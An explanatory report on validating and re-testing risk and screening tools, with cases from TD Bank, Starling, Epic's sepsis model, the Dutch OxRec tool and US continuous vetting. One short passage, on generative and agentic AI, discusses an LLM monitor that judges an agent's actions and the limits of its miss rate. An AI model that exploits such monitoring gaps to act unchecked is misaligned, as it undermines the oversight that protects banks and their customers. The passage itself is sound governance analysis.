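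An annual review need not include a full validation. A reviewer can read the monitoring results, confirm that nothing important has changed and leave the full set of tests for another year. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, addressed how often models need validation in *Model Risk Management* (2025), a bulletin for banks with up to $30 billion in assets. According to the bulletin, older guidance had recommended full validation at "some fixed interval", which some had taken to mean every year. It says that even small banks with simple models had carried out full annual validations or set up in-house modelling teams. The OCC told banks that it did not require annual validation and would not criticise a bank solely for a validation frequency it had reasonably chosen.

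In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance for banks of all sizes with SR 26-2, which sets no minimum interval for validation. The timing and frequency vary with the model's purpose and method, how often and how much it changes, and the limits of the data. The agencies say that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", though they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that stem from poor management of models. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

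The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model to complex methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories. The definition excludes deterministic rules that don't rely on such theories. A rule that flags every cash deposit above a set sum would probably fall outside it, even though that rule misses a launderer who splits his deposits. The change may matter little for the simplest rules. A 2021 statement on money-laundering systems had already excluded stand-alone tools that flag transactions on a single factor, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

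Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists early warning metrics and override analysis among the subjects that the new guidance no longer discusses in detail. Override analysis examines how often staff depart from a model's output and how those cases turn out. A bank can still do it as part of outcomes analysis, which the new guidance keeps, but a manager who builds a monitoring plan from the new text alone may not think of it.

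The OCC (2026) said the revision was meant to reduce unnecessary burden and promote examination according to risk. Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, said that the old guidance predated generative AI, created "a great deal of regulatory uncertainty" and held back innovation (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The law firm Davis Polk adds that examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it had the force of law.

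The argument for flexible test intervals is sound but incomplete. A year between tests is far too long for a card-fraud model that criminals probe every day, and may be needlessly short for a stable model that affects few decisions. Re-testing the stable model also takes time that could be used to test the fraud model.

But a bank can set the testing frequency according to risk only if it knows the risk, and its latest estimate comes from its last test. A tool that applicants have learned to beat flags fewer people and creates less work, so it seems to need less frequent testing. A maximum interval between tests protects against that mistake. Banks may still set one under the new guidance, and those that removed it to save money would need another way to notice a rise in missed cases.

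### Generative and agentic AI

The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2 because they consider it "novel and rapidly evolving". The American Banker essay accepts that a framework built for statistical models was a poor fit for language models, but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it. Banks still have to manage the risk, and Sullivan & Cromwell note that general governance expectations continue to apply, but no document described what a sufficient test of such a tool would be.

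*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that attorneys general wanted lawmakers to move in the opposite direction from the banking agencies.

In April, the agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's account from mid-November, lists two later documents but no such request. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors published the first, a framework for state examiners, in September. The OCC issued the second, *Super Intelligence* (2026), for its own examiners on 4 November, taking the title from the federal government's new term for AI. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes an FDIC request for comments on a different subject, its examinations of banks' information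 technology.

The OCC's framework gives banks some guidance on what to test, though it creates no new requirements and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. According to Steptoe, the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if it can give different outputs for the same input, or if its behaviour changes with model updates, prompts or a supplier's modifications. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* reports that the OCC also encourages tests with misleading inputs and with similar prompts, to see whether the system behaves consistently.

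This makes the triggers for reopening an approval more important than they are for a conventional model. If a firm uses a language model to judge whether an agent's actions are dangerous, the approval should specify the model version and its exact instructions. A change to either, or to what the agent is allowed to do, should reopen the approval. Steptoe point out that new permissions can alter an agent's risk even if the model stays the same. A monitor with a 20 per cent miss rate may be tolerable while the agent only drafts emails, but not once the agent can make payments.

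### A vendor's validation and the buyer's own

Many organisations buy their risk tools, and the vendor usually supplies a validation report. The buyer may treat that report as its own validation, although the vendor's cases, definitions and threshold may differ from the buyer's. The 2011 guidance applied validation equally to purchased models. The 2026 guidance keeps the principle that someone inside or outside the bank should validate a vendor's product, but it is less demanding about how. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a vendor may withhold its code and data. A buyer can still test the tool's outputs against its own cases with known outcomes.

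One hospital tool shows how large the difference can be. Epic, a US supplier of patient-record software, sold a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, done after hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it.

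Wong and colleagues examined 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. Epic had reported an accuracy index of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model, on the same scale as the polygraph's, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18 per cent of all stays. About one alert in eight was correct.

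Epic replied that a hospital has to tune the model before using it. Choosing another threshold would not have improved the result, because the index covers all thresholds. Other tuning, such as retraining the model on local patients, might have helped. But if a tool needs local tuning to work, the vendor's figures apply to a tuned version that the buyer does not yet have.

Epic's definition of success was part of the problem. The original model used clinicians' own orders, including antibiotics, among its inputs, so a high score could reflect what a doctor already suspected. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, retested the original model at Michigan and counted only the scores it gave before clinicians recognised the illness. Its accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. A buyer of a hiring tool can make the same check by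 asking how many of the bad risks it flags were already obvious to the recruiter.

Epic released a revised model in 2022. The health news site STAT reported that the company had changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The 2021 figures therefore do not describe the revised model. A good result at one hospital also would not validate it for another, because local training gives each hospital a different model.

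The safest way to test such a tool is to run it for a few months without showing staff its scores, then compare the scores with what happened to each patient or applicant. This takes time, and a vendor that offers a discount for signing this quarter may not want to wait. US banks may soon face less pressure from supervisors to insist on such a test. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* reports that the agencies have proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on suppliers, partly because banks had applied it too uniformly. Under the proposal, a bank would match its checks to the risk of each supplier and could accept some of the remaining risk.

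## Re-testing a tool after approval

Re-testing checks whether the figures in a tool's approval still hold. The checks work best in a fixed order, because a failure in an early one can invalidate the later ones. For example, an estimate of misses from a sample of cleared files is of little use if a tenth of applicants never went through the tool. A firm should start by confirming which cases reach the tool and comparing them with the cases at approval. It can then re-examine a sample of cleared cases and compare the tool's scores with what later happened, before deciding whether to recalibrate, restrict or withdraw the tool.

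### Which cases reach the tool

Ruth Pell, who is responsible for the tool in the running example, first compares the number of applications in the recruitment system with the number in the tool's log. Applications that never reached the tool would not be in the log, so she needs both numbers. Suppose the recruitment system holds 10,000 applications and the log holds 9,200. The other 800 people applied through an agency's website that nobody had connected to the tool. Recruiters have treated them as cleared because they have no flags. If one in 50 is a bad risk, the group includes 16 bad risks, and the tool would have caught about 13 of them.

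A tool can also process cases without running the intended check. Starling, a British app-based bank, screened its customers' names for people under financial sanctions. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined the bank £29 million, and its *Final Notice* (2024) attributes part of the screening failure to a wrong setting. From July 2017 to January 2023, the system compared individual customers with only 39 of the 3,088 names on the UK sanctions list.

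A test record would probably have revealed this fault. Anyone who entered a made-up customer under a name picked at random from the list would have had a 99 per cent chance of seeing the system fail. Counting customers would not have revealed it, because they did go through the system. According to the FCA, the bank had no method for testing the system, at launch or later, and no record that anyone had tried. Test records are similar to seeded errors, except that they test the tool instead of its reviewers.

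Starling also kept no figures on how many sanctions alerts its system produced. The system produced none about individual customers for seven months, and the bank noticed only when it reviewed the whole process in January 2023. The tool in the running example flags 12 or 13 applicants in a normal week. If flags arrive at random, the chance of a week with none is about four in a million, so Pell should treat a week without flags as a fault until she knows otherwise.

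### Comparing inputs with those at approval

Next, Pell compares this year's files with those in the validation data. She looks at how many have missing fields, which countries and jobs they come from, and how the scores are spread. These comparisons can reveal some kinds of drift within days, long before a bad hire has had time to steal.

Analysts often condense the comparison into a single number, the population stability index. They sort cases into bands, usually by score, and work out each band's share of all cases at approval and now. The index adds up one term for each band:

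PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

It is zero if no share has changed, and any change up or down increases it. Under the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means that the population is stable, 0.1 to 0.25 means a moderate shift, and anything higher means a large one. Here is the calculation for a tool with three bands:

| Risk band | At approval | Now | Contribution to the index |
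|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.50) = 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20) = 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

The total counts as stable, even though the high-risk band has grown by half. A firm that investigates everyone in that band now has 3,000 investigations per 10,000 applicants, up from 2,000. If the growth continued to come from the low band, the index would not pass 0.1 until the high band reached about 33 per cent of applicants.

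The index is even less useful against applicants who have learned to beat the tool. When the tool in the running example catches 100 bad risks instead of 160, the share of applicants flagged falls from 6.5 to 5.9 per cent. The index is only 0.0006 when calculated on two bands, flagged and cleared. It also cannot reveal a fault that has existed from the start. Starling's setting was wrong from 2017, so comparing 2022 with 2018 would have meant comparing two faulty years.

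A high index can also be harmless. A recruitment drive at universities might halve the high-risk band without making the tool less accurate. Pell can use the index to decide where to look first, but she should also check each band separately and set her own limit for the bands that matter, such as a 20 per cent rise in the number of high-risk applicants.

### Sampling the cleared files

To find out what the tool is missing, somebody has to re-examine files it has cleared. Suppose an investigator takes 300 cleared files at random, uses evidence the tool never had, and recognises every bad risk she meets. While the tool catches 80 per cent of bad risks, 40 of the 9,350 cleared files are misses, and the chance that she finds none is:

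(9,310 ÷ 9,350)³⁰⁰ ≈ 28 per cent

If the tool has fallen to 50 per cent, 100 of 9,410 cleared files are misses, and the chance is about 4 per cent. (The formula lets her draw the same file twice. Without repeats, the first figure is nearer 27 per cent.)

A clean sample is therefore some evidence that the tool still works, since it is about seven times as likely with the healthy tool as with the degraded one. A single miss is no reason for alarm either, since 36 per cent of such samples contain exactly one miss with the healthy tool, compared with 13 per cent with the degraded one. These figures depend on how many of the bad risks the investigator recognises. If she recognises only half, she will report a clean sample 53 per cent of the time with the healthy tool and 20 per cent with the degraded one.

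If a check of n cleared files finds no misses, the true share of misses among cleared files could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true share is p, the chance of finding no misses in n files is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. That chance falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3.

If a firm checks 300 files and finds no misses, the limit is 1 per cent, or about 94 misses among 9,350 files, so the sample does not rule out that misses have more than doubled. If it checks only 150 and finds none, the limit is 2 per cent, which is the share of bad risks among all applicants, so the firm can't be confident that its tool is doing better than one that flags people at random.

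A larger sample makes the test more reliable but costs more. In 1,500 cleared files, Pell should expect about six misses from the healthy tool and 16 from the degraded one. If she investigates whenever the count reaches 11, she will detect the fall about nine times in ten and raise a false alarm about once in 16 tests. At $20 a file, the test costs $30,000, but an extra quarterly test is worth only $25,000 to this firm. She could instead sample 375 files a quarter for $7,500 and keep a running total of misses, though she would then take longer to notice a sudden change.

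She can also sample more heavily from files just below the threshold. Suppose 1,000 cleared files have scores close to it and contain 20 of the 40 misses. If she checks 150 of those and 150 of the other cleared files, her chance of finding at least one miss rises from 72 to 97 per cent. But she must then weight the results by the size of each group. She should expect about 3.4 misses in the 300 files, and dividing 3.4 by 300 would give a miss share of 1.1 per cent when the true figure is 0.43.

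However, sampling is unlikely to find very rare misses. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice* (2025), the cryptocurrency firm Coinbase Europe failed to apply some of its monitoring rules fully to 30.4 million transactions. After rescreening them, it sent the authorities 2,708 reports of suspicious activity. If each report concerned one transaction, about one in 11,000 transactions was reported, and a random sample of 300 would have had a 97 per cent chance of including none of them. Test records for each of the firm's 21 rules would have been more likely to expose the fault.

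### Comparing scores with outcomes

The most informative check compares the tool's scores with how the people it scored turned out. Banks do this as part of the outcomes analysis still expected under SR 26-2. But the results come late and are incomplete. A dishonest bookkeeper may not be caught until three years after being hired, and by then the firm may be using another version of the tool.

The firm never sees an outcome for people it turned away. A lender can't see whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and an employer can't see whether a rejected candidate would have stolen. If the firm rejected all 650 flagged applicants without investigating them, it would never discover that 490 of them were good. The missing outcomes also harm any tool the firm retrains on its own staff records. If it rejects everyone with a forged diploma, the records will contain no thefts by people with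 forged diplomas, and the retrained tool may give forgery no weight.

A firm can fill the gap by accepting some flagged applicants at random, but this can be expensive. Of 50 flagged applicants in the running example, about 12 would be bad risks. At $10,000 for each bad hire, the experiment would cost about $120,000. A lender might do it with small loans, but a bank can't open accounts for sanctioned people to test its tool.

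Investigating the flagged applicants costs less, and Pell's firm already does it. But the investigators' findings are only a substitute for real outcomes, and an investigator who knows the tool flagged someone may look harder for a reason to agree. Pell can reduce this bias by mixing in a sample of cleared files and not telling investigators which files the tool flagged.

Without such a sample, the outcomes the firm sees make the tool look better than it is. Suppose investigators find every bad risk among the flagged files, but only one miss in ten comes to light within a year. If the tool flags 160 of 200 bad risks, the firm knows of 160 caught and 4 missed, so the catch rate appears to be 98 per cent when it is really 80. If applicants then learn to beat the tool and it flags only 100 of 200, the firm knows of 100 caught and 10 missed, so the rate appears to be 91 per cent when it is really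 50. A manager could report this second result to the board as comfortably above the 80 per cent in the approval.

### People who try to evade the tool

Drift is often accidental, but people with something to hide have a reason to cause it. They can learn a tool's rules by trial and error, by sharing what they find, or by paying someone inside the organisation. They can also look for an organisation whose tool is easier to get past. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which TD Bank accepted as part of its guilty plea in 2024, gives examples of both.

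Da Ying Sze, who laundered money in New York, New Jersey and other states, tried many financial institutions and moved most of his funds through TD because he found its procedures by far the most permissive. Another group of launderers paid money into US accounts and withdrew it from cash machines in Colombia. In 2019, managers at TD acknowledged that the launderers were moving to TD because other banks had tightened their controls. Withdrawals in Colombia from TD accounts rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021. Five branch employees took bribes to open accounts, and some helped lift blocks on those accounts.

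A tool can face worse cases because a competitor has improved its own tool, even if neither the first tool nor its owner's business has changed. Re-testing has to allow for this. Successful evaders may score very well, so part of every sample should come from all cleared files, not just those near the threshold. Evidence that is hard to fake, such as a degree confirmed by the university, is likely to stay useful for longer than a keyword in a CV. Keeping the exact rules secret also slows evaders down, but it makes it harder for an honest applicant to challenge a wrong flag.

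### Recalibrate, restrict or withdraw

Pell should decide how she will respond to each possible result before she sees it, because a recruiter with vacancies to fill will find reasons to dismiss a bad one. The right response depends on what caused the result.

Recalibrating means adjusting the threshold or the weights the tool gives to different evidence. It works when the scores still rank people correctly. If a new records provider makes every score five points lower, Pell can lower the threshold by five. Recalibrating does not work well against evaders with excellent scores, because a lower threshold would mostly send more good applicants to the investigators. A recalibrated tool also needs a test on cases nobody used to adjust it, or the result will make the tool look better than it is.

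Restricting a tool makes sense when it fails for one group. If it catches only 30 per cent of bad risks among foreign applicants, the firm can investigate those applicants by hand and keep using the tool for the rest. But somebody has to check that the restriction is working. In September 2021, Starling agreed with its regulator to stop opening accounts for high-risk customers while it repaired its controls, but it then opened 54,359 such accounts. A consultancy found that nobody had told the engineers who had to change the systems about the restriction.

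Withdrawing a tool makes sense only if the alternative is better. Even after its decline, the tool in the running example finds 100 bad risks among the 590 files it flags. Investigating 590 randomly chosen applicants would uncover about 12. The firm should keep the weakened tool until it has a replacement, and tell everyone who relies on it that it now misses half the bad risks.

Whichever it chooses, the firm also has to recheck the cases the tool cleared while it was faulty. Starling rescreened 3.5 million customers in two weeks and got about 48,000 alerts. Coinbase's rescreening identified 184,790 transactions for people to review. According to the Central Bank of Ireland, that review started about nine months after the rescreening and took until March 2025, so some reports reached the authorities more than three years after the transactions. Because reviewing the results can take much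 longer than rerunning the software, a firm planning such an exercise should budget mainly for reviewers.

### What TD Bank's executives knew

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, failed the first check in the procedure for more than a decade. Its software raised an alert when a transaction matched one of about 40 rules. From about 2011, the bank's monitoring left out domestic electronic transfers between banks, most cheques and many other types of transaction. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the bank did not monitor 92 per cent of its transactions by number, or 74 per cent by value. The unmonitored transactions were worth about $18.3 trillion and included both lower-risk and higher-risk payments.

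From at least 2014 until late 2022, the bank added no rules and made no substantive changes to the limits in the ones it was running. It introduced Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, in 2017 but did not screen Zelle payments until 2020. It then used wire-transfer rules that flagged personal customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 in five days. Because the bank capped personal Zelle activity at $10,000 in 30 days, Zelle payments could hardly ever trigger those rules.

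Around 2011, the bank had also switched off several rules about large cash deposits by businesses, intending to test and recalibrate them. They stayed off until late 2022. During that time, one laundering group paid more than $122 million in cash into a single account without triggering an alert. The U.S. Department of Justice calculates that one of those rules would have produced about 161 alerts.

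The bank had many warnings. In 2013, regulators fined it $37.5 million over an earlier fraud, and the OCC told it to set up procedures for adding rules as risks changed. Its own auditors found in 2018 that one set of rules relied on an outdated list of high-risk countries. In 2020 they found the bank still had no procedure for adding rules, and it still had none a year later. Three consultancies also reported weaknesses. Employees proposed ways to monitor the unmonitored transfers in 2012, 2019 and 2020, without success.

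Money was a large part of the reason. Executives expected every department's budget to stay flat each year. The bank spent less on US money-laundering controls in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26 per cent. At a budget meeting in 2019, managers postponed work on new rules because it would mean "new data and a lot of work effort". For some country rules, executives approved changes to limits only if the number of false alarms would stay the same or fall. A firm that accepts only such changes will never correct a limit that lets too much through.

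The bank and its US parent agreed to pay a $1.43 billion fine and forfeit $452 million. *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*, the Justice Department's announcement of the plea, adds that the bank accepted an independent monitor and took back bonuses from its chief executive and others.

These facts describe neglect more than inattention, because people with authority appear to have known the tool was failing and left it. No bank can monitor everything equally, and leaving low-risk payments alone can be a sensible use of money if the bank has weighed the risk. But this bank had made no systematic review of its exclusions since 2008, and in 2012 it had even raised its risk rating for the unmonitored transfers, largely because nobody was monitoring them. The bank's own admissions weaken any defence of the executives on these grounds, though the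 individual executives were not parties to the plea agreement.

Inattention also contributed. Throughout 2020, the head of the bank's US money-laundering controls received regular reports in which Sze's network stood out for the amount it spent on bank cheques. She was the only recipient, but she did not read the reports carefully because she assumed that other executives also received them.

A bank can neglect threshold testing, which examines transactions just below its alert limits, while telling its committees that the testing is being done. In 2018, another US bank settled a criminal case partly because it had stopped this testing. The same executive, then a deputy, told a TD committee that TD tested every rule this way. By then TD had effectively stopped, and between 2018 and 2022 it tested only one of its rules. A committee member would have learned more by asking for the latest test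 results than from her assurance.

### A fault that nobody noticed

The Dutch probation service is a clearer case of inattention. In 2018 it introduced OxRec, which estimates how likely a suspect or convicted person is to reoffend. Probation staff used it about 44,000 times a year when advising prosecutors and judges. Metro's *Algoritme schatte de kans dat veroordeelden opnieuw de fout ingaan* (2026), a newspaper report on the Dutch justice inspectorate's findings, explains that the software had mixed up the formulas for prisoners and suspects since its introduction. It also used wrong figures.

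The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026) reports that about a quarter of recommendations contained a wrong estimate. The Directoraat-Generaal Straffen en Beschermen (2026), a department of the justice ministry, puts the software faults at 21 per cent of cases for general reoffending and 6 per cent for violent reoffending. Most of the errors made people look less dangerous than they were, especially drug users and people with severe mental illness. The inspectorate did not examine how many of the wrong estimates probation staff or judges had followed, so nobody knows how much harm they did.

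Staff had been given little reason to doubt OxRec. According to the ANP news agency report *Inspectie berispt reclassering om algoritme over recidivekans*, an internal podcast told them that their own judgement without the tool was about as reliable as tossing a coin. Important settings in the tool were based on 16- to 24-year-old data about Swedish prisoners.

Calculating a few cases by hand and comparing the results with the software's could have exposed the swapped formulas before launch. Comparing several years of estimates with later convictions might have exposed them too, though the sentence and supervision that follow an estimate also affect whether someone reoffends.

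Van Bruggen (2026), the Dutch state secretary for justice, told parliament that the inspectorate's investigation had revealed the nature and scale of the problems with OxRec. The inspectorate contacted the probation service and the ministry in mid-2025, and the service announced in February 2026 that it would suspend its use of the tool. Some officials may therefore have known of the faults for months while the tool remained in use.

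### Different remedies for neglect and inattention

More testing is the remedy when people aren't checking a tool closely enough. The probation service needed someone to check the formulas, and Starling needed test records and a count of its alerts. At TD, another audit would mostly have added to the findings that managers had not resolved. Telling the board would not have been enough either, because the bank's boards already received the auditors' findings and the plans for dealing with them.

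Managers who neglect an approved tool should face consequences they can't postpone. A bank could refuse to launch a payment service until its monitoring system covers that service. At TD, this would have delayed Zelle or forced someone to pay for new monitoring rules. A bank could also stop rewarding executives for holding down costs at the expense of this work. In their self-assessments, two of TD's senior compliance executives praised themselves for keeping costs flat without taking on too much risk. If part of their pay had depended on closing audit findings, postponing the work would have reduced it.

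Starling falls between the two. In March 2021 its regulator wrote to the bank that it was screening customers only against sanctioned people known to live in the UK or have UK links, and noted that the bank had accepted the risk with little explanation. Yet in 2023 the bank treated the wrong setting as a discovery. Some people there evidently knew that the screening was narrow, even if nobody had realised that it left out almost the entire sanctions list.

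Coinbase Europe was legally responsible for its monitoring, but the American company Coinbase Inc. ran the system. Coinbase Inc. found the first fault in August 2021 and two more in April 2022, and corrected each within weeks. It did not tell Coinbase Europe, and in June 2022 the group gave other regulatory problems priority over the rescreening. In February 2023, Coinbase Europe finally received a document describing the problem, but it asked no further questions for three months. A contract requiring Coinbase Inc. to report faults promptly would have helped, but only if someone at Coinbase Europe had followed up on the reports.

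## Re-examining people and suppliers who were cleared once

Ruth Pell can re-test her screening tool every quarter and still employ someone who became a bad risk after passing it. Re-testing improves the screening of future applicants, but it doesn't check the staff and suppliers that the firm cleared years ago and may never have examined again.

### Why a clearance ages

A clearance reflects a person's circumstances on the day of the check. That person may later run up gambling debts, fall ill, or come under pressure from someone who wants the firm's customer list, so a check that was sound at the time may no longer be useful.

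Access can also grow while the clearance stays the same. Suppose the firm hired a warehouse assistant in 2018 after checking his identity and criminal record, which was enough for that job. He moved to the purchasing office in 2021 and can now approve payments of $50,000. He may be as honest as ever, but nobody has looked at his finances, and misjudging him would now cost the firm far more.

Sometimes the first check was wrong because the applicant deceived the firm. Someone who used a forged diploma or another person's name will probably pass again if the firm repeats the same check, because it relies on the same false evidence. A second check is more useful if it uses different evidence, such as the opinion of colleagues who have watched the person work.

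Suppliers change in similar ways. A supplier may get a new owner, pass the work to a subcontractor, or move from printing brochures to running the payroll.

### Periodic, continuous and triggered re-examination

Periodic re-examination repeats the check at fixed intervals. Until recently, the US government re-examined people with Top Secret clearances about every five years and those with Secret clearances about every ten. An investigator can interview the person and people who know them, and so learn things that no database contains. But each examination takes hours, and everyone has to answer personal questions, even though the great majority have nothing to hide. Because examinations are years apart, an agency also might not discover problematic behaviour until years after it began, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025) from the Performance Accountability Council,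 which leads reform of US government vetting.

Continuous vetting is automated checking of records about people already cleared, in place of or between periodic re-examinations. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most US government background investigations, runs the largest such system. DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* lists checks covering terrorism, foreign travel, financial activity, crime, credit and public records. Software can repeat these checks cheaply and often, but it can find only what somebody has recorded, so it may miss a person who sells secrets for cash and has an excellent credit score.

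Record checks also intrude on people differently from periodic reinvestigations. Nobody has to sit through an interview, but the employer monitors everyone's debts and contacts with the police. People also have to review the alerts. In 2017, Defense Department officials said they could not afford both record checks and periodic reinvestigations, according to the trade news site Executive Gov.

A triggered re-examination follows an event such as a promotion, an arrest or a worried call from a colleague. It costs the firm little because few people are examined, and it can pick up behaviour that leaves no record. But it often depends on colleagues, who may keep quiet out of loyalty or report someone out of personal dislike.

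Triggers can also discourage people from seeking help. An employee who thinks he will lose his job if he sees a psychiatrist may not go. The US government's new vetting questionnaire has questions about only the most serious mental illnesses. The council describes this limit as part of an effort to reduce stigma.

### How many problems go undetected

Suppose a firm has 10,000 cleared staff, and 0.5 per cent of them develop a disqualifying problem each year. That makes 50 new problems a year. Assume for now that nobody leaves and that every check finds whatever it is able to find. The number of undetected problems at any time is then:

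new problems a year × average years until detection

If the firm spreads its examinations evenly over the years, a problem goes undetected for half the re-examination interval on average. With 50 new problems a year, re-examination every ten years leaves 50 × 5 = 250 problems undetected at any time, and re-examination every five years leaves 50 × 2.5 = 125.

Now suppose that the firm adds monthly record checks, which can see half the kinds of problem. The 25 visible problems a year last about half a month each, and the other 25 wait for the five-year examination:

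(25 × 1/24) + (25 × 2.5) ≈ 1 + 62.5 ≈ 64

Nearly all of the 64 are of the kind that records don't show.

| Arrangement | Undetected problems | Full examinations a year |
|---|---|---|
| Examination every ten years | 250 | 1,000 |
| Examination every five years | 125 | 2,000 |
| Examination every ten years, monthly record checks | 126 | 1,000 |
| Examination every five years, monthly record checks | 64 | 2,000 |
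| Monthly record checks only, ten years after everyone's last examination | 251 and rising | 0 |

Adding record checks to a ten-year cycle works about as well as shortening the cycle to five years. If a full examination costs $1,000, the five-year cycle costs an extra $1 million a year, or $100 per person. Record checks are the better purchase if they cost less than that, including the time spent on alerts.

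Running the record checks daily instead of monthly would leave only one fewer undetected problem. If the firm could find new records that raised the share of problems it can see from 50 to 60 per cent, the number of undetected problems would fall from 64 to about 51. Broader records would therefore help the firm more than the "real-time" monitoring a vendor might advertise.

The last row is the most worrying because record checks are the only source of information, so problems that records don't show build up for as long as the people stay. After five years, record checks leave as many undetected problems as five-year examinations alone, and after ten years they leave as many as ten-year examinations.

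The assumption that a full examination finds everything is optimistic. If examinations are held every five years and each recognises only half of the problems that records don't show, those problems last an average of 7.5 years. About 189 are undetected at any time, even with monthly record checks. To choose between these arrangements, an organisation needs to know what its examinations find as well as how often it holds them.

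Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. A firm that checks 10,000 people monthly runs 120,000 checks a year. If one check in 1,000 wrongly flags somebody, perhaps because he shares a name with a debtor, the firm gets 120 false alarms and 25 correct flags a year. If the errors fall at random, an employee with no problem has about an 11 per cent chance of at least one false alarm over ten years. In practice, the errors probably fall repeatedly on some of the same people, because the same confusion over a common name can recur every month.

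### The Washington Navy Yard

On 16 September 2013, Aaron Alexis, a computer contractor, entered a building at the Washington Navy Yard with a valid pass and a hidden shotgun. He killed 12 people before police shot him dead. The Navy had granted him a Secret clearance in 2008, and at the time of the shooting his next scheduled re-examination was still about five years away. The Navy and the Defense Department both investigated how he had kept the clearance.

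The first check had gone partly wrong. Alexis did not declare that Seattle police had arrested him in 2004 for shooting out the tyres of a car. Investigators learned of the arrest from his fingerprints but did not obtain the police report. The account that reached the Navy said he had deflated the tyres and did not mention a gun.

There were more warnings after he received his clearance. Police in Georgia arrested him for disorderly conduct in 2008. In 2010, police in Texas arrested him after he fired a shot through his ceiling into the flat above. He said it was an accident, and prosecutors did not charge him. His Navy superiors knew about the arrests but did not report them to the office that decided on clearances. He left the Navy with an honourable discharge in 2011, and a contractor hired him the next year while his clearance was still valid.

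In August 2013, while working in Rhode Island, Alexis told local police that people were following him and using a microwave machine to send vibrations through his hotel walls. The police passed their report to the nearby naval station. His employer also learned of his behaviour and called his mother, who said he had been paranoid before. The company withdrew his access for two days, then restored it without telling the Navy. The shooting happened less than six weeks later. Navy investigators concluded that he would have lost his access if the company had reported what it knew and officials had acted on it.

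Monthly record checks might have revealed the two later arrests. They would probably have missed the episode in Rhode Island, because the police didn't arrest him. That episode called for a triggered re-examination, and several people had enough information to start one. The company seems instead to have considered whether he was fit to work that week.

Hindsight makes the signs look clearer than they were. Alexis visited two veterans' hospitals that August about insomnia and told staff that he had no thoughts of harming anyone. Most people who behave strangely at work are not dangerous, and without his pass he might have attacked somewhere else. But a reviewer would only have had to ask whether a man who believed he was under attack by microwaves should still hold a clearance, without having to predict a shooting.

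### Continuous vetting in the US government

The Defense Department's reviews of the shooting recommended continuous checks on people with clearances. The government now runs these under Trusted Workforce 2.0, a vetting reform that began in 2018. The council reported that by the end of 2022 agencies had enrolled all staff who held national security positions.

The main claim for the new system comes from the Defense Department. According to the Performance Accountability Council, the department now receives potentially adverse information three years sooner on average for people with Top Secret clearances and seven years sooner for those with Secret clearances.

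Those gains of three and seven years are surprisingly large. If problems arise evenly over time and examinations happen on schedule, even instant detection would save an average of only 2.5 years under a five-year cycle and five years under a ten-year one. Late reinvestigations may explain part of the difference, since the government had a backlog of about 725,000 investigations in 2018. Alerts may also be more common soon after someone's last examination.

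The claim is about problems that appear in records, so it doesn't measure how many others the checks miss. "Potentially adverse" information also includes alerts that turn out to be trivial or wrong. Even successes can be hard to interpret. Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* describes a terrorism alert that DCSA received in January 2021, three days after it enrolled the man concerned and eight years before his next scheduled reinvestigation. The system usefully brought the information to DCSA quickly, but it did not discover the threat, because another agency was already investigating him.

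The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has looked at whether officials can measure how well the reform works. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) examined 305 statistics that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) uses to oversee vetting. They came from seven agencies that together report on more than 90 per cent of people with clearances. GAO found that 63 per cent of the statistics were inaccurate or incomplete, including 86 per cent of those on continuous vetting.

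GAO compared the statistics with the agencies' own case records but could not check whether those records were right, so the true error rate could be higher.

DCSA miscalculated its average processing times, which made the government look faster than it was. It was supposed to leave out the slowest 10 per cent of cases and average the rest, but it also left out the slowest cases in each phase of the process. The General Services Administration, for example, appeared to take 28 days over the first phase when the correct figure was 36. The error lasted from 2020 to 2024, and GAO found that it made the Defense Department appear to have met a target that it had missed.

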